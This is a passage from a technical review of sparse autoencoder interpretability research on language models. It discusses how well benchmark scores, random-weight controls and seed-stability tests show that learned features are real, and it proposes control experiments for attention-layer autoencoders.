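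*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest large set of attention SAEs, which covers the attention output of every layer in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers evaluated them by how well they reconstruct activations and preserve the model's performance. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attention SAEs captured a substantial share of the variance in nearly every layer but preserved performance less well than SAEs on the residual stream or MLP output. With the same number of active features, dictionaries of 65,000 features gave less stable results across layers than dictionaries of 16,000. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces. If so, widening a dictionary to cover more words could make its individual features less dependable.

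### What the top examples hide

The 20 strongest examples are only about a quarter of 1% of the average feature's activations in 10 million tokens. With 20 of 24,576 features active per token, the average feature is active on about one token in 1,200, or about 8,000 times in total. The "board", "Which" and pets features all fit their descriptions well at high activations and much less well at low ones, so a dashboard without examples from the lower ranges would make all three look more specific than they are.

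Top examples can also suggest a description that fits the text but not what the model computes. Two descriptions, such as "a question" and "words after *Which*" in a set of quiz questions, may agree on nearly all ordinary text, and raters will tend to choose the more familiar one. A good score doesn't show that the description matches what the model computes, since SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well.

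Examples of activity also don't show where a feature fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with a million features. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 examples of text that activates it and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Most features scored well. But among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

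Blinded human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples, so the quality of the generated texts does not explain the failures. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, which is another reason to be cautious about very large dictionaries.

The same test would need changes to work on attention SAEs. Tian and colleagues cut each example down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, and they kept only features that still responded to at least 90% of these snippets. This requirement and a minimum number of examples together removed 79% of the features they had sampled from the million-feature SAE. An attention feature often depends on a source token much further back. If the word "dog" appears 50 tokens before the token where the pets feature is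 active, the snippet omits it, and the test would discard the feature without measuring its sensitivity.

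## Do good scores show that the features are real?

A good score is evidence that a feature is real only if artefacts tend to score worse. Researchers have checked this by building artificial activations from known features, freezing parts of an SAE at random values, and training SAEs on language models with random weights. The main tests on language models all used the residual stream rather than attention activations.

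### What the benchmark scores measure

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight of them. Besides loss recovered and an automated interpretability score, the most important here are sparse probing and causal editing.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept such as "this text is in French". The researcher runs labelled texts through the SAE, averages each feature's activation over each text, and picks the $k$ features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. A simple classifier then learns to detect the concept from those features alone, and its accuracy on new texts is the score. Guessing gives about 0.5, but a more useful baseline is the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the residual stream's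 coordinates in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B without an SAE.

Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related facts alone. In the version called RAVEL, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which feature activations to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then decodes the result and puts it back into the model. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the target fact but preserve all the others. A method trained directly on the task, without an SAE, reached 0.87.

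The remaining measures test for particular faults or uses. Absorption occurs when a broad feature such as "starts with S" does not activate on some S-words because a narrower feature covers them. Unlearning measures whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both measure how cleanly ablating a few features erases one concept from a classifier. Chanin (2026) recommends against using either in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With 500 features ablated, both scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

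### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction $f_i$, and each artificial activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so a perfect match was possible. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

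In one setting, every feature was active in one out of 160 activations. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3. JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did about as badly. Yet the three designs that failed explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a decent reconstruction. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for other solutions.

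In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active in one of every 16 activations and the rarest in one of every 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

Some features activate far more often than others, which explains much of this. The most common 7 to 9% of features produce 50 to 59% of all activations, so an SAE can miss more than 90% of features and still capture most of the variance. The most common 43% produce nearly 99% of activations. TopK's dictionary therefore covered far more of the feature activations in the data than the others did, but explained variance did not reflect this difference.

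An SAE can also reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and can account for 12% of its squared length. If 20 directions were chosen one at a time and each removed only 8% of the squared length that remained, less than a fifth would be left. An ordinary encoder chooses all its features at once and does worse. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEs that choose features one at a time can exploit interference between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

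SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it, and TopK again did best. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between true features and their nearest SAE directions was 0.64. BatchTopK needed 100 active features to explain 89%, and its average cosine was 0.49.

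Benchmark scores give some evidence of how well an SAE has recovered the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial data, and those that matched the true features better tended to score higher on sparse probing. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the classifier used one SAE feature. When it used 16, however, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting a single true feature, although the average cosine between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with near-perfect scores could therefore have quite different dictionaries.

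All these tests assume that activations are sums of sparse features with fixed directions. If a language model works differently, an SAE's success or failure on artificial data may not carry over. TopK's advantage did not clearly carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random TopK SAEs again scored close to a fully trained one.

### Autoencoders with random parts

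On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns freely.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns freely.
- A frozen encoder keeps the directions that determine when features are active at random values. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

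They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, always on the residual stream. Here are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random starts:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
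| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures combine the best results of different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did no better at probing than the raw coordinates of the residual stream.

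Across both models and all three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other comparisons. Some of the ties on editing also tell us little because, in layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, both kinds of SAE scored about what an edit with no effect would score (0.51 to 0.53 for fully trained SAEs and 0.48 to 0.52 for restricted ones).

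Some baselines also don't change the part of the SAE that a score depends on. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features are active, which the decoder doesn't affect once training ends. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its features. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the five-feature probing score at 0.86, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore score well on probing because of what its encoder has learned.

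The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for interpretability and probing, which don't use the decoder. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, and its probing score was significantly below that of full training. For editing, which uses the decoder, the frozen decoder is more relevant, and it scored only slightly above 0.5. So the scores do distinguish learned parts from random ones when the baseline freezes the part that the test relies on.

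The soft-frozen decoder came closest to full training on editing, but its directions are less random than they sound. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\, d_0 + 0.6\, u$$

where $d_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. By choosing $u$ well, training can raise that to about 0.6.

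Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction can reach a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out exact matches, but not directions that are 30 times better aligned than chance. Their test of stricter limits is harder to dismiss. When the cosine with the starting direction had to stay above 0.95, training could raise the cosine with a feature to only about 0.3, yet the editing score was still 0.68. Apparently an SAE can support such edits with directions that match the underlying features poorly, perhaps by combining many directions.

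Chanin also tested an SAE that had learned nothing at all. It had random weights and a single activation threshold, chosen to give the same L0 as the Gemma Scope SAE. Its scores fell on all six measures in the test:

| SAE | Interpretability | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

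An interpretability score of 0.69 for random features is no better than a language model would get on SAEBench's test by always answering "inactive". Of the 14 texts for each feature, 10 are random, and most features are inactive on most random texts, so that strategy would score about 10/14, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so guessing gives 0.5 and their scores are not comparable with Chanin's.

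More recent controls suggest that stricter tests better separate learned features from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE features with neurons and random directions at layer 19 of a language model, using passages written to fit each feature's name. Neurons and random directions were active on so much text that they scored 36–66% even on passages written for a different feature, while SAE features scored 2–4%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), an SAE also outperformed a random dictionary at matching related items, although both had about 125 active features on average.

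A fair comparison needs similar sparsity, which random SAEs don't reach by themselves. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that SAEs with random decoders in one layer of a vision model had 1,177 active features per token, compared with 552 for trained ones, and still reconstructed worse. Even when the average number of active features is equal, the distributions can differ. The random dictionary in the matching study had a median of only 50 active features, and 11% of its features never fired on the sample used to set its threshold.

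### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high scores depend on the language model's training. They used the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal version of each model and on four others:

- the model at initialisation, before any training
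- a version with every weight redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original token embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

To score a feature, a language model read an explanation of it and judged whether highlighted tokens in a text activated it. The noise version served as a check on this scoring, since it gives an SAE almost nothing consistent to find. For Pythia-6.9B, the noise version scored near chance, while the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. In the smallest models, however, random weights led to noticeably lower interpretability scores, and Heap and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues had found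 a clear difference between trained and random weights in a one-layer model.

Random weights can preserve interpretable structure for the same reason that $W_O$ does. Multiplying a sum of sparse properties by a matrix changes only their directions, and an SAE can learn the new directions about as easily as the old ones. Real transformers are not linear, but small random networks also preserved much of this structure, and in some experiments seemed to make activations sparser. In a randomised Pythia-6.9B, one feature in layer 12 was active on "small" and one in layer 24 on "tasks". Both are easy to explain because each responds to a single word.

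The trained and random models differed in how many words their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, over its top examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In models with random weights, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

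The noise version had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. The trained model differed in having a group of features that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. With random weights, features that responded to more words generally had worse explanations. Average interpretability scores did not show this difference, and they hardly changed when the researchers used a tiny dictionary that reconstructed the activations poorly.

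A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Karvonen and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. Gerasimov and colleagues later used a different scoring task and also found high scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, so the effect is not limited to one pipeline. However, the features from the random GPT-2 did not recur when they retrained the SAE from another random start. The kind of data probably matters too. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. This may be because a chess concept such as a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, while a single word often carries meaning by itself.

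### What follows from the controls

The controls show that a good score does not prove that a feature is real. Some features with good scores may still be real, and neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues claim otherwise. Suppose that 90% of real features and 80% of artefacts pass a test. If a feature has a 50% chance of being real before the test, passing raises that chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If only 10% of artefacts passed, the chance would rise to 90%.

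How strongly a good score suggests that a feature is real therefore depends on the control and the type of feature. A feature that responds to several different phrases with the same meaning is better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, because random models have many single-word features. Comparing average scores can miss this difference, since two groups of features can have the same average even if only one contains abstract features.

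A feature that also appears in a random model can still matter. For example, a model may carry information about Arabic script before training and then learn to use it in later layers. The random-model control shows only that finding the feature is not evidence of learning.

### A matching control for an attention autoencoder

Random weights affect attention layers differently from the residual stream. A head with random queries and keys has not learned which tokens are relevant, so its output is a more or less arbitrary average of information from earlier positions. High-level context features might still appear in a random model, because such an average can show, for example, that a text contains many words about pets. Induction features probably would not appear, because they require the head to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. An average score over all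 features would mix these two kinds.

For layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, a researcher could run the control as follows:

1. Choose the claim and the test before looking at the features. For example, the claim might be that the layer has features for completing repeated phrases, and the test might measure specificity, sensitivity and source tokens on new text.
2. Train an SAE on the concatenated head outputs and record its L0, explained variance and dead features.
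3. Make three altered copies of the language model. In one, redraw all the weights with the mean and variance of each original matrix. In another, redraw only the query, key and value matrices of layer 5. In the last, redraw only that layer's queries and keys.
4. Train an SAE on each copy with the same text, dictionary size and L0. Rescale each head's output to its original average size first, so that a change of scale doesn't decide which heads the SAE reconstructs best.
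5. Return to the original model and train SAEs with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder. A fully random direction draws about equally on all twelve heads, which makes it easy to tell from a trained feature. A stricter baseline takes the trained directions and randomly rotates each head's 64 numbers, which preserves how much a feature draws on each head.
6. Explain and score a random sample of live features from every SAE, without telling the raters or the scoring model where each came from. Include texts that fit other features' explanations, and score the source tokens separately.
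7. Compare the results by family of features as well as overall.

Loss recovered is not a useful measure for the copy with all its weights redrawn, because that copy predicts text badly whatever is done to its activations.

Redrawing only layer 5 is the most informative version. The heads then receive their normal input, so a feature that appears in this copy describes information that was already in the residual stream. If a feature appears in the original but disappears when only the queries and keys are random, it depends on the heads' learned attention patterns. We would expect this of an induction feature.

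One random copy could give an unusual result by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the randomisation and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies scoring at least as high as the original}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

With 19 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The 19 extra SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small would take about 13 hours, at about 40 minutes each, and cost about 25 dollars, not including the cost of explaining their features.

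## Would another training run find the same features?

If a feature reflects the language model rather than an accident of SAE training, another training run should usually find it. Retraining can expose features that are artefacts despite their good scores, such as those from a randomly initialised GPT-2.

The test usually changes only the seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. Almost all published results come from the residual stream or MLP outputs.

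### Matching features from two runs

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the next. Researchers compare the features' directions by cosine similarity and usually count two features as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but such matches hardly ever happen by chance. For a given direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14.

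The simplest method matches each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The alternative, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose run A has two features, run B has two, and their cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, so the nearest-neighbour method counts both as found. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 0.3 + 0.8. A2 then doesn't count as found, because its similarity to B2, 0.4, is below the threshold. In practice the choice makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

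Requiring the encoder to match too makes a bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoders. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports both measures for one set of SAEs. About 50% of live features had a close decoder match, but only 35% passed the stricter test.

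### How many features recur

The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B is the lowest of their main results. Two runs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. Most features either had a close counterpart in the other run or were paired with an unrelated feature, with few cases in between. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

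Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one run, they estimated the probability of reappearing:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, so a second run would match about 75% of the first run's features. This is far above 42%, but the two results come from different sites, dictionary sizes and matching rules. About half the features were stable, which the researchers define as reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 8 to 10% were unstable, which they define as reappearing in at most 5%.

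All these runs processed the training data in the same order. This probably makes features easier to match, so the published figures may be too high (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*).

The type of SAE also makes a large difference. These are results from Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
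| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones at equal sparsity, which is usually explained by L1 SAEs trading some reconstruction quality for stability. They can also trade a higher L0 for it, since the L1 SAE with 91 active features reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and still has more stable features.

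Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. Their TopK SAEs agreed most across runs, with an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features, and their L1 SAEs agreed less. Dead and very rare features may explain part of the disagreement. A feature that never activates is unlikely to move towards the same direction in every run, so it lowers the average over the whole dictionary. The L1 dictionaries in this study had many more rarely active features than the TopK ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention the same possible explanation but leave the question open.

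Studies agree more about the effect of L0, the number of features active at once. In TopK SAEs, more active features mean less overlap between runs. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three L0 values on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and measured the share of features that recurred in all three runs. It was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, 69% of the dictionary was dead, but even among live features only about 16% were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is barely sparse.

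### What the unstable features are

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. In GPT-2, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the automated explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar constructions. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

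Unstable features also contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and measured how much explained variance fell and how much next-token prediction worsened. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, they removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, but removing the unstable features did much less damage. Stable features are also more likely to have very high activations, which may account for some of the difference.

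Some features that don't recur are still easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its best match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would want to know about.

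An unstable feature may also be one of several equally good descriptions of something real. Suppose that a model represents the time of day in a plane, with activations spread evenly around a circle. Any two different directions span the plane. SAE activations can't be negative, however, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover all of it. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The first run rebuilds the activation (2, 0) as

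$$2\,(1, 0) = (2, 0)$$

and the second as

$$2\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + 2\,(0.5,\ {-0.87}) = (2, 0)$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point on the circle perfectly and use the same number of active features on average. But the closest directions between the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), so no feature counts as recurring. The two runs recover the same plane and differ only in how they divide it.

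Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and twenty lay in one shared plane. Learned features matching the first eighty reappeared in nearly every run, while those matching the twenty in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, they found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured other runs' unstable features well. This region is much larger than a plane, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. The artificial-data experiment shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but any particular unstable feature in GPT-2 could have another cause.

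The same geometry can also make arbitrary features look stable. If the second run's directions were only 30 degrees from the first run's, the cosines would be 0.87 and all three features would pass. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched features are active. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best match. Most matches therefore seem to be the same feature rather than a nearby direction. This check provides little evidence about features without a match, which could come from a region that each run divides differently.

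Lim and colleagues also predicted from a single run which features would recur. They used a simple classifier with six statistics, including how often a feature is active and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, with features in crowded regions recurring more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would leave more room for arbitrary choices. Training the classifier requires data from several runs, and nobody appears to have tried it on attention features.

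### Dictionary size, absorption and the wrong L0

Changing the settings can change the features as much as changing the seed. Suppose a concept comes in two varieties, with activations (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). A dictionary with room for one feature reconstructs them best with the direction (1, 0), leaving a squared error of 0.25 on each. A larger dictionary can remove the error by giving each variety its own feature, which is called feature splitting, and still have only one feature active at a time. Both new directions have a cosine of 0.89 with the old one, so nearest-neighbour matching would match both to the old feature, while one-to-one matching would match only one.

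Splitting makes it unclear which dictionary size gives the right features. Leask and colleagues, cited by Paulo and Belrose, show that a second SAE trained on the first one's directions can break them into more specific parts. They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of basic features. Paulo and Belrose conclude something similar from their own results, and treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

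Splitting can also cause differences between seeds. If a dictionary has one spare entry, two runs may use it to split different concepts. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for artificial data with 80 true ones. The true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their matches in the dictionary, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

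In language models, the effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs with larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

A dictionary that is too small can also mix features that occur together. Researchers call this mixing hedging. For example, if the feature (1, 0) is always active and the feature (0, 1) is active half the time, half of the activations are (1, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). The single direction with the lowest squared error is then about (0.85, 0.53), which matches neither feature. Every run would find this mixture, so a feature that recurs across runs can still be wrong.

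Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. The activation for a token such as "lion" might contain one direction for "starts with L" and another for the animal. Representing them with separate features would require both features to be active. If the "lion" feature's direction includes both parts, that feature is enough, and the "starts with L" feature stays off. Different runs might absorb different words, so their "starts with L" features could point in nearly the same direction but be active on different tokens. Comparing decoder directions would not reveal this difference.

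Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, but both made their runs agree more. They found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, although the usual test for it was designed mainly for the residual stream.

L0 can also be set too low or too high. If two features are active on a token but the SAE may use only one, training favors learning their sum as a single feature. If the SAE must use more features than the token contains, it adds whatever features reduce the remaining error, and these can vary from run to run. In artificial data, Song and colleagues found that both mistakes reduced agreement between runs and with the true features. They suggest using agreement between runs to choose L0, since reconstruction error keeps falling as L0 rises. But agreement isn't enough on its own, because it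 would also be high if every run learned the same sum of two features.

### Attempts to make features more stable

Longer training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Archetypal SAEs, one proposed remedy, build every direction as a weighted average of fixed reference points obtained by clustering the training activations. In the original experiments, every run began with the same decoder. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between nearest features (one minus their similarity) was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. A common starting point can therefore make dictionaries agree even if training does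 not bring them together. The same problem affects comparisons within the original Gemma Scope, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 \right)$$

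Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Adding a weight penalty raised the share of live features that recurred under the strict test from less than 2% to about 35%, but it also left about 90% of the dictionary dead. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so 35% is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would give much of the same benefit, but they did not test this. Their share without the penalty was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues, using a looser matching rule, found 64% of features stable in the same model without a weight penalty.

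Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain how each feature's encoder and decoder relate to each other:

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If an activation equals $5d_i$, the feature's value is then exactly 5, before any bias. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, presumably the residual stream, SAEs trained this way agreed more across seeds throughout training. They also had almost no dead features, which would make the method worth trying on attention outputs.

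Another approach is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it for only about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average interpretability score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary SAE, and its one-feature probing accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.66. During the final training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Pooling multiplies the training compute by the number of runs, though a modest number was enough. It also discards interpretable features that only one run finds, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

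### Testing attention features

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often features recur across training runs of SAEs on attention activations. Gerasimov and colleagues mention the low effective rank of attention outputs as a possible source of the shared subspaces in the residual stream. If they are right, attention SAEs might be less stable than the residual-stream SAEs in their experiments.

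However, many features can share a few dimensions and still be recoverable if each has a distinct direction and few are active together, so low rank alone would not make them ambiguous. Ambiguity is a greater concern for a head that copies many different words. Each head of GPT-2 Small outputs only 64 numbers. If one head carried 600 word features, as the induction head in GELU-2L seems to, it would have about nine features per dimension, close to the ten per dimension in the artificial plane. But 64 dimensions leave much more room to keep directions apart than two do.

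Word-specific features also activate rarely, and rarely active features recur less reliably. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, matched features that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active features. Induction features for unusual words may therefore be less stable than broad context features.

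McDougall and colleagues' description of Gemma Scope 2 indicates that its extra seeds cover attention SAEs too, so a researcher could test whether attention features recur across seeds without training anything. They could match features between the attention dictionaries and compare the share that match with the share for the residual stream at the same layer. The comparison should include only live features. In one of the attention SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of the dictionary is dead. Counting dead features in such a dictionary could put the matching share at 24% even if every live feature had a match.

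For SAEs on the concatenated head outputs, comparing each head's slice of the direction separately would also help. For example, a feature might have a slice of length 0.8 for head A and 0.6 for head B. If a second run finds the same slice for head A but a perpendicular one for head B, the overall cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The feature fails the usual threshold even though its head A slice is identical in both runs. As with head attribution, multiplying each slice by its head's block of $W_O$ first would remove the heads' arbitrary scale. Training five SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 Small would take a little over three hours on one GPU.

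## Does the model use the feature?

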